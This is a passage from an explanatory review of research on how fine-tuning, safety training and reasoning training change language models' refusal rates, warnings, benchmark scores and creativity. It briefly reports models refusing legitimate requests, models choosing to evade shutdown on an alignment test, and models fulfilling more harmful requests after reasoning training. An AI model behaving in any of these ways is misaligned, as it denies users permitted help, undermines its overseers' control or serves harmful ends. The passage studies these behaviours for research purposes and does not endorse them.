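Any fine-tuning on the same prompts might change that rate, so Han also trained control models. They had the same prompts, training recipe and number of examples as the style models, and only the text of the example answers differed. Han trained each kind with three seeds and measured the change in the answer rate, in percentage points:

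| Example answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and restyled | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Long answers cut to the restyled length | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

Training on restyled answers raised the rate, and training on the original answers lowered it. The two means differ by 2.34 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.60, so the form of the examples mattered, not just the prompts or the recipe. The evidence that restyling raises the rate above the original model's is weaker, because chance could explain the increase in two of the three runs.

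Han added the cut answers to find out whether length was responsible, but their results fell between those of the other two groups. Cutting also changed more than length, reducing the share of examples with a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7% and the share with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5%. The models trained on cut answers still wrote about 1,300 characters, so the short examples had not taught them to be brief.

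A fourth group of examples was short but kept the hedges and questions. Models trained on them wrote briefly, with a median of 195 characters, but results varied by 4.2 points across the three seeds, more than the gap between the restyled and original groups. The fourth group's examples also ended on a question more often than the restyled ones (15.2% against 3.1%), and Han generated them with a different kind of prompt. It is therefore unknown whether brevity, missing hedges or some other feature of the restyled text made the models answer more often.

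Han also split the change in stereotyped answers with the formula from the refusal example. $A$ is the share of ambiguous questions that the model answers, $L$ is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, and $S$ is the share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer. For the first style model, $S$ rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more questions and 0.09 from a higher stereotyped share. Across 17 comparisons between a trained model and the original, the answer-rate term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, while the stereotyped-share term stayed between 0.00 and +0.45.

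The formula holds by algebra, so the only finding is that nearly all the change was in the answer rate. Han declines to conclude that the models' underlying preferences stayed the same, because training changed which questions they answered.

A later stage of the project shows that a rise in the stereotyped share doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more prejudiced. Han gave the style model safety training with 2,757 preference pairs, and the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535. The stereotyped share still rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, because answers that went against the stereotype fell more steeply, from 223 to 40. Of the 535 remaining stereotyped answers, 517 were on questions where the style model had already given a stereotyped answer, and only 11 were on questions it had declined.

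### Missing warnings and shorter answers

The other behavior was whether the model gives unprompted warnings when it discusses investments, for example that the customer could lose the money invested. Han took the list of required warnings from a Korean industry rulebook and searched for them with two text-matching programs, one strict and one loose. The strict program found 27.6% of the warnings in the original model's answers and 6.1% in the style model's. The loose one found 36.4% and 14.0%, so the gap was about 22 points with both programs.

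The style model's answers are much shorter, which is an obvious possible explanation for why it gives fewer warnings. Han first tested this with a regression that adjusted for answer length. The effect of style training changed sign, so that at equal length the style model seemed more likely than the original to give warnings. Han rejected this result because the training itself affects length.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the prompts are half simple questions and half questions about risky products:

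| Question | Original model | Style model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 600 characters, warnings in 10% | 100 characters, warnings in 2% |
| Risky | 1,500 characters, warnings in 60% | 600 characters, warnings in 20% |

Style training reduces warnings on both kinds of question. But among 600-character answers, the style model gives warnings in 20% of cases and the original in only 10%, because the original's 600-character answers are all about simple questions. In general, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, comparing treated and untreated cases with the same mediator value $m$ means comparing

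$$E[Y(1) \mid M(1) = m] \quad\text{with}\quad E[Y(0) \mid M(0) = m]$$

and these are averages over different cases whenever the treatment changes $M$. The usual advice is therefore not to adjust for anything that the treatment affects.

Han then assigned the length instead. An instruction in the system prompt requested 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and both models answered the same 192 prompts at every length. Each model therefore faced the same mix of simple and risky questions in each comparison. Han also grouped answers by the length requested rather than the length written, since sorting by actual length would have brought the original problem back. The table shows the style model's rate of warnings minus the original's, in percentage points:

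| Requested length | Loose program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The 22-point gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, which is still more than chance could explain. At 100 and 200 characters, the remaining differences could be due to chance.

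A 100-character answer may be too short to include warnings, whichever model writes it, so the longer lengths are more informative about what training changed. The comparison with the 22-point gap is also imperfect, because that gap came from a smaller set of 48 prompts and Han's records don't show for certain which model wrote which of those earlier answers.

The experiment shows that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the gap, but not that style training actually worked through length. Asking the original model for 200 characters may also make it drop its bulleted lists, and the warnings may have been in those lists. Style training could have removed the lists directly, in which case it would have acted through format, with shorter answers as a by-product.

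We also can't subtract the remaining 5 points from 22 and conclude that 17 points passed through length. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this subtraction has no clear causal meaning when the direct effect varies with the mediator, and here the direct effect seems to vary with the requested length.

An older result has the same limitation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer. Replacing that reward with one for length alone still produced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Rewarding length was enough to produce those gains, but the normal reward could have produced some of them in other ways.

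Assigning length can also provide evidence against a suspected route. In another stage, Han trained the model on examples that included the required warnings. At every requested length, the resulting model's rate of giving these warnings was 60 to 82 points higher than the original's. When asked for 800 characters, its median answer was 620 characters long and the original's was 1,062, so it did not give more warnings by writing more.

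### Confidence as a mediator inside the network

A mediator can also be inside a model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), the treatment is a direct change to a model's internal activity rather than a change in training. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. As the model answered 500 other questions, they raised or lowered its confidence by adding this difference to its activity or subtracting it.

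The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence. Because the researchers set the push themselves, this is good evidence that the push changes how often the model abstains.

They then considered two mediators. The push could move probability from abstaining to the real answers (a confidence shift), or it could change how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence (a policy shift). With $X$ for the strength of the push, $M_1$ for the confidence shift and $M_2$ for the policy shift, the main parts of the model were

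$$M_1 = a_1 X, \qquad M_2 = a_2 X, \qquad \text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The effect through confidence is $a_1 b_1$, the effect through policy is $a_2 b_2$, and $c'$ is the direct effect:

| Route | Estimate | Share of the total effect (−0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | −0.55 | 67% |
| Policy shift | −0.22 | 26% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |

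The shares add up to more than 100% because effects on the logit scale aren't additive. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the relative sizes meaningful. They report that the two mediators together account for 93.3% of the effect, but the direct effect is too large for us to conclude that only 7% is left.

Another reason the split is less secure than the overall effect is that the confidence mediator is so close to the outcome. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. The mediator measures how the gap between those same probabilities changed. It will therefore account for much of almost any effect, but it explains little about what happened earlier in the network.

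In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which came closer to setting the policy directly. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so they had to find a different wording. An instruction meant to set a mediator therefore needs to be tested on every model in the comparison.

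### Mediators for creative writing

For the creativity experiment, four mediators seem worth testing: refusal, length, format and sampling entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the $i$-th possible token has probability $p_i$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is near zero when one token is almost certain. Post-training could lower this entropy and so make the model's stories more alike, even if the model still assigned some probability to more unusual ones.

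*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes between mediators that an experimenter can set and mediators that an experimenter can only encourage. If the mediator can be set, it can become another factor in a factorial experiment. Otherwise the experimenter can randomize an encouragement, such as Han's length instruction. The four mediators call for different methods:

| Mediator | How to control it | Main risk |
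|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Compare prompts that every version answers, or start every reply with the same opening sentence of a story | The shared prompts may be unusually tame, and the opening sentence shapes the story |
| Length | Request the same set of word counts from every version | Some versions may follow the request more closely than others |
| Format | Block bullets, headings and bold type during sampling | The model may write awkwardly around the block |
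| Sampling entropy | Adjust each version's temperature until average entropy matches | A high temperature can make stories incoherent |

Blocking an output during sampling is often more reliable than telling the model to avoid it. While preparing training data, Han told a model not to write in Chinese, which made no difference, but blocking Chinese characters during sampling reduced the share of contaminated answers from 17.1% to zero. Matching entropy requires access to the model's probabilities and a working temperature setting, which Parikh's one-word census showed many public models lack.

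To estimate the natural effects of length, the experimenters would first let the versions with and without safety fine-tuning write freely. They would then ask each version, prompt by prompt, for a story of the length the other had written. They should also ask each version for a story of the length it had just chosen itself. If that request changes the score, the instruction has an effect of its own, and the experimenters can't attribute the whole difference to length. Karouzos and colleagues' test with an empty reasoning block would have benefited from a similar check. All of this requires more stories from existing models but no more training, although conclusions about the recipe still depend on the number of seeds.

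The mediators also overlap. A refusal is a very short answer, and a story in bullet points may be shorter than one in paragraphs. Analyzing each mediator alone can therefore count the same lost points toward refusal, length and format. *Challenges in Statistics* lists effects that run through several mediators as an unsolved problem in general. For stories, it would help to restrict the analysis to prompts that every version answers, then vary length and format as two factors in the same experiment.

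Entropy needs extra care as a mediator when the outcome is output diversity. A model that spreads its probability widely tends to write more varied stories, so entropy is nearly as close to diversity as Gemma's confidence gap was to abstaining. Entropy would be more informative as a mediator for quality. If matching the entropy of two versions removed a difference in their quality ratings, the company could try a new temperature before it changed the training.

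## Does safety training make models less capable?

The term *alignment tax* is older than most of the experiments on it, and it originally covered much more than test scores.

### From extra cost to lost points

The idea goes back at least to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that a project that wants its advanced AI to be aligned needs extra code and testing, and can't always do things the fastest way. He expected such a project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner.

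Wiktionary's entry for "alignment tax" traces the term to a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano in August 2019. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea, described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. The tax was what he would give up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants. A reader commenting on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, described the tax as an "extra technical cost for safety".

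LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term broadly, counting developers' time, computing and lost performance relative to building an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system makes it useless.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, divided the drawbacks of alignment into three taxes. A *performance tax* is a lower score on some capability. A *development tax* is the money, computing and labor that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment adds before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three.

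Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in extra compute. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 40%, but the same method should give 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

Most experiments measure only the performance tax, as a drop in benchmark scores. Safety training can have no performance tax and still cost a lot in staff and computing.

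### Which model is the baseline?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the narrow definition as a formula. If $\Phi(\theta)$ is the benchmark score of a model with weights $\theta$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after safety training. Leike's performance tax uses the same baseline. The trouble is that much more than safety training may happen between the two models. If $\theta_{\text{inst}}$ is the model just before safety training, the formula splits into

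$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = [\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{inst}})] + [\Phi(\theta_{\text{inst}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})]$$

and only the second bracket has anything to do with safety training. The first is often a large negative number, because ordinary post-training raises many scores. On the school mathematics problems in Karouzos and colleagues' tests, where Olmo 3's Think version beat its base model by 37 points, the formula gives an alignment tax of −37 points. A real loss of several points from Think's safety examples would be invisible.

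Christiano originally worried that people would be tempted to use an unaligned system because it was more capable. The pretrained model is also the wrong comparison for assessing that worry, because few customers want a raw text predictor. Their realistic alternative to a safe assistant is one trained equally well but without the safety training.

Sun and colleagues depart from their own formula in their experiments. They start from models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and they use those same models as the baseline. This removes the first bracket, but the second still mixes the effect of the safety examples with the effect of any further training on a finished model. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training instead, or with one trained on the full recipe without the safety data. The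 Tülu 3 ablation used the second method and found no overall loss.

Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 doesn't answer the question either, because they differ in the safeguards around the model, not in its safety training.

### InstructGPT and the first measurements

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made it well known that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce some capabilities. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced these losses without making people like the answers less.

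InstructGPT's training did not target harmlessness, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), although these losses are often cited as an effect of safety training. The model forgot some other things as it learned to be useful in the way its users wanted. It forgot less when its training also included pretraining text, which supports the same explanation.

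Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, used human feedback to train models of several sizes to be harmless as well as helpful. They compared these models with counterparts that lacked this training on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models got worse with the training. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the trained models did better than their counterparts when they saw only the question, and equally well when they also saw worked examples. Similarly, among models first trained on Python code, the feedback training made small ones worse at programming and large ones better.

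Size may not be the only reason the large models fared better. Bai and colleagues point out that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the large models best. InstructGPT's largest version was even bigger, yet OpenAI still mixed pretraining text into its training to limit performance losses. The comparison with raw models also doesn't isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because learning to follow instructions could raise a large model's scores by more than harmlessness training lowered them.

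One of Bai and colleagues' experiments came closer to isolating harmlessness. They trained preference models, which score answers, and gave errors on harmlessness 1 to 10 times the weight of errors on helpfulness. Increasing the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This trade-off shrinks with size, but it was measured in preference models, and an assistant trained with them might behave differently.

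In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. They then trained it on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted only the capability lost in this second step. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while its common sense scores rose at first and then fell.

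They then tried several ways to limit the damage. The best was also one of the simplest. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before the second step and $\theta$ the weights after it, they used

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Averaging gave up some reward, but for a given reward it usually preserved more ability than stopping early, penalizing large changes in the weights or training only a small set of added weights. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the new data. How much ability a model loses therefore depends on how developers train it as well as on how aligned they make it.

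### A "safety tax" on reasoning

Reasoning models renewed interest in the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to a model that could already reason, then tested which abilities it had lost. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to reason at length.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples, for five passes. In *SafeChain*, the model reasons at length about a harmful request before it answers. In *DirectRefusal*, which Huang and colleagues made, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal.

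They measured accuracy on AIME24 and MATH500, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science. For safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 65.20 | 40.40 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
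| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 91.60 | 58.59 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 87.40 | 51.52 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 48.80 | 35.35 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points relative to s1.1-32B, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. The SafeChain model was still almost 16 points more accurate than Qwen-32B-Instruct, so using that earlier model as the baseline would make safety training appear to improve accuracy.

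Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety in this kind of training. The drop in reasoning scores from DirectRefusal is much too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The SafeChain result is less certain because nearly half of the drop in its average comes from AIME24, which has only 30 questions. The fall there from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers. The 4.2-point fall on MATH500 is stronger evidence, at about twice the standard error for 500 questions. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much these figures would change with another seed.

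Their results for two other reasoning models fit the word "unavoidable" poorly:

| | GPQA, DeepSeek32B | Harmful answers, DeepSeek32B | GPQA, LIMO32B | Harmful answers, LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.56 | 50.7 | 49.49 | 29.5 |
| After SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.1 | 41.41 | 30.5 |
| After DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.3 | 34.85 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek32B lost only one point after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data suited it because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, and they point out that DeepSeek32B's safety also improved less. The smaller safety gain would be consistent with a trade-off if every model lost capability at a similar rate as it became safer. But LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer, so improved safety can't explain its lower score.

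### Safety or short answers?

DirectRefusal teaches two lessons at once. One is to refuse harmful requests, and the other is to think for one sentence and then stop. A model that applied the second lesson to a competition problem would do badly even if it had learned nothing about harm. Separating the two requires four datasets, and Huang and colleagues tested versions of only two:

| | Long, varied reasoning | One fixed sentence of reasoning |
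|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
| **Harmless requests** | Not tested | Not tested |

The most useful addition would be a control model trained on 1,000 harmless questions, each with the same one sentence of reasoning and a short answer. If this training also cut average accuracy to around 32%, the form of the examples would explain the loss, and calling it a safety tax would be a mistake. If accuracy did not fall, refusals would be the likelier cause. Han's experiment with restyled Korean answers included similar control models and found that the form of the examples mattered.

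The other missing dataset, harmless requests with long reasoning, would help show whether any loss from SafeChain comes from its safety content or from further training itself. Any further training can make a model forget, particularly when it repeats a small set of examples five times. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many words each model wrote on the mathematics problems or how many of the problems it refused, though they could have learned something from both counts without new training.

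Neither dataset in the experiment taught the model when *not* to refuse. DirectRefusal contains only refusals, whereas the safety data for Tülu 3, a different model, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a small, uniform dataset of refusals can badly degrade a reasoning model, but it is only weak evidence about what a developer with a mixed dataset should expect.

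### Safety training that kept reasoning scores

Huang and colleagues used only SFT and left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same loss of capability. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two methods on smaller models. For SFT, they fine-tuned each model on one of three safety datasets. For reinforcement learning, they used the prompts from one of these datasets, STAR-1, and a reward model scored the trained model's own answers.

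The safety column below shows the models' scores on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. The reasoning column averages their scores on GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME problems.

| Safety training | Safety, DeepSeek 7B | Reasoning, DeepSeek 7B | Safety, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
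| SFT on SafeChain | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning made both models much safer and did not lower their average reasoning score. Only one of the eight scores fell, by 1.2 points, for Qwen3-8B on GPQA. The trade-off between safety and reasoning is therefore avoidable, at least for models of this size and on these tests.

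In Jia and colleagues' results, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of training method, although they present the results as a case for reinforcement learning over SFT. With the same prompts, the two methods' reasoning scores differ by 1.4 points in one model and 0.4 in the other, while scores across the three SFT datasets differ by up to 8 points. Like reinforcement learning, SFT on STAR-1 left average reasoning intact, and it more than doubled the DeepSeek model's safety score.

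SafeChain weakened reasoning in both models and made neither safer, much as it had with LIMO32B. Training intensity could also matter. Jia and colleagues' learning rate was a tenth of Huang and colleagues', and they trained on SafeChain for one pass instead of five because they had found that longer training damaged reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also offer an explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning. They measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a reasoning model often reconsiders. On AIME24, the average was 3.12 for the original DeepSeek model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1. They argue that SFT narrows the model's search for solutions and so harms its reasoning. But the SFT model scored 46.9% on AIME24, slightly above the original's 46.3%, so its lower entropy did not come with a lower score on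 this test.

The reasoning tests would miss refusals of legitimate requests. A model that refuses a nurse's question about overdoses has become less useful, but mathematics and science problems contain few requests like that. Refusal rates on harmful prompts can't reveal this problem either, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

### Which abilities suffer?

An average can hide a loss in one ability behind stable scores elsewhere. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT alone and then with SFT followed by DPO:

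| Test | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The model's general knowledge hardly changed, but its score for following precise instructions fell by 12 points. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the same two stages lowered the IFEval score by 24 points, while its GPQA score rose by 4. The measured alignment tax for either model therefore depends heavily on which tests are included.

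Sun and colleagues also added 10,000 ordinary examples to the safety data to try to preserve ability. In the SFT version of Qwen, the IFEval score fell further, from 57.3 to 53.4, and GPQA fell from 34.2 to 23.6. Ordinary data can evidently harm a finished model too, so it is risky to attribute a decline after safety training to the safety examples.

Their own remedy acts on the updates. At each step, training computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to move the weights. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient $g$ for the safety data and others for small samples of general tasks. They then remove from $g$ whatever part lies in the directions that affect the general tasks:

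$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. To a first approximation, a small step along $\tilde g$ improves safety and doesn't affect performance on the chosen general tasks. With this change, the SFT version of Qwen recovered most of its lost ability to follow instructions, scoring 63.0 on IFEval compared with the original's 64.3. It was slightly less safe, scoring 87.4 on StrongReject instead of 90.5.

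The method's headline figure is harder to interpret. The version with both SFT and DPO raised Qwen's "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety, so a test with a very low starting score can have a very large effect on the average. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 out of 100, which alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points of improvement.

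### Alignment before post-training

Safety training can also begin much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. In one version, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as accepting or evading a shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% for the ordinary model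 and 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

This came with somewhat lower ability. Across seven benchmarks, the finished models averaged:

| When the documents were added | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 0.45 |
| In the last tenth of base-model training | 0.47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 0.47 |

The drop of four points out of 49 is about 8% of the score, although Tice and colleagues call it a minimal tax. Some tests dropped more than the average. With the documents present throughout, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on an easy science test and from 0.66 to 0.55 on a test of physical common sense, while the IFEval score did not change.

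It isn't clear that the alignment content caused these losses. Adding documents throughout pretraining also changed the order of the other data, and each run was too expensive to repeat with new seeds. The project produced a nearly ideal control, a model trained on the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems behaving badly, but the published capability comparison omits it. If that model lost as many points, the cause would be the addition of synthetic text or the new data order, rather than how the text portrays AI.

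### When reasoning training weakens safety

Conversely, reasoning training can make models less safe. Huang and colleagues found that it raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% for s1.1-32B, 50.7% for DeepSeek32B and 29.5% for LIMO32B. This increase is why the models needed more safety training.

Huang and colleagues observe that the models that gained the most accuracy also gave the most harmful answers. Three models are too few to establish this pattern, and they learned reasoning from different data. The researchers also downloaded the models instead of training them, so they could not control what else had changed.

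Like Latif and colleagues, Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with reasoning switched on. For example, its safety score on requests involving deception was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without.

The switch can't show how reasoning training changed the weights, so a more direct test is to compare a model before and after training on harmless reasoning. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* did this with 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general problem-solving. After training, Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B version fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. GPQA scores stayed within 3 points of the originals.

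The same training did not reproduce this result in Qwen2.5 at 14 billion weights, or in small models from Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral families, which is a reason not to treat the effect as universal. Some of these models may still have become less safe, because the researchers counted a case only if safety fell *and* reasoning held steady or improved. Gemma missed this standard partly because its mathematics got worse, though its safety results were also mixed. Ministral is the clearer exception because it did not fulfill more harmful requests after training, although its reasoning got much worse.

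Even where safety did fall, reasoning training may not be the cause. In Lu and colleagues' small models, DPO on general preference data lowered refusals by 24 to 32 points without any reasoning training. To attribute the Qwen result to reasoning, researchers would need a control model trained on the same problems and final answers without the written-out reasoning.

The researchers looked inside the models for a mechanism. From the original model's internal activity, they derived a "safety direction" $\hat S$ that points from compliance toward refusal. They then measured how far training had moved the activity $h$ along it:

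$$d = (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}) \cdot \hat S$$

In the layers that seemed most involved in refusing, the 7-billion-weight model had moved away from refusal, with an average $d$ of −7.08. Penalizing the square of this movement during reasoning training restored safety in both Qwen models and preserved their reasoning scores, so the loss of safety was also avoidable. Movement away from refusal explains the loss better in the larger model. In the 3-billion-weight model, the rate of harmful answers had doubled, but the movement went in opposite directions in different layers and averaged −0.013.

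## Do reasoning training and safety training make models less creative?

Most tests for an alignment tax use questions with right answers, such as mathematics problems. Training that doesn't hurt a model's performance on these could still make its stories and poems duller or more uniform. People who suspect this often blame "alignment", which can mean training on safety data or preference optimization on everyday requests. Reasoning training could also be the cause.

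### Base models against "aligned" models

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions on tasks where being predictable is a handicap. The four were Meta's Instruct model and the Tülu 3 checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models heavily favored 7, while the base models favored it only slightly. The post-trained models' choices looked more even when they were asked for ten numbers in a row, largely because they avoided repeats. Their lists most often contained no repeats, whereas a random list of ten such numbers most often contains three.

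The models also played hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors against a program that used their move probabilities to choose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places and the program searches the most likely one. The score is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would average 71.4 in hide-and-seek and 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

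| Model | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tülu, after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tülu, final | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 | −36.9 | −50.1 |

SFT and DPO caused most of Tülu's losses. In hide-and-seek, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 45 points in SFT and 36 in DPO, but only 3 in the final stage, which rewards checkable answers and is the closest thing here to reasoning training. That small loss is weak evidence that the final stage does little harm to creativity, because the model was already very predictable by then.

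For creative writing, West and Potts had three of the 70-billion-weight models write four-line poems on everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. On each of four subjects, people compared 15 poems in pairs, five from each model. Separate groups of comparisons covered originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The table shows how many of the four contests each model's best poem won:

| Contest | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu, final |
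|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would have won all the originality contests about once in 81 tries. But each poem took part in only about eight comparisons per contest, and winning depends on a model's best poem rather than its average one. A model whose poems vary a lot will produce more extreme ones, so the base model could have won without being more original on average. People also disliked many of its poems, and their median preference rank was 10.5 out of 15.

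People's preferences barely correlated with originality (−0.08) but correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34). West and Potts suggest that training on such preferences may therefore favor pleasant over original writing. This explanation does not involve safety training.

In this study, "aligned" means post-trained, so a model that had learned to follow instructions without seeing any safety examples would also count. Tülu 3's SFT data mixed safety examples with many other kinds, and West and Potts did not vary any of them separately. The results are good evidence that post-training makes Llama 3.1 more predictable, but they can't show whether safety data contributed.

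### SFT or preference optimization?

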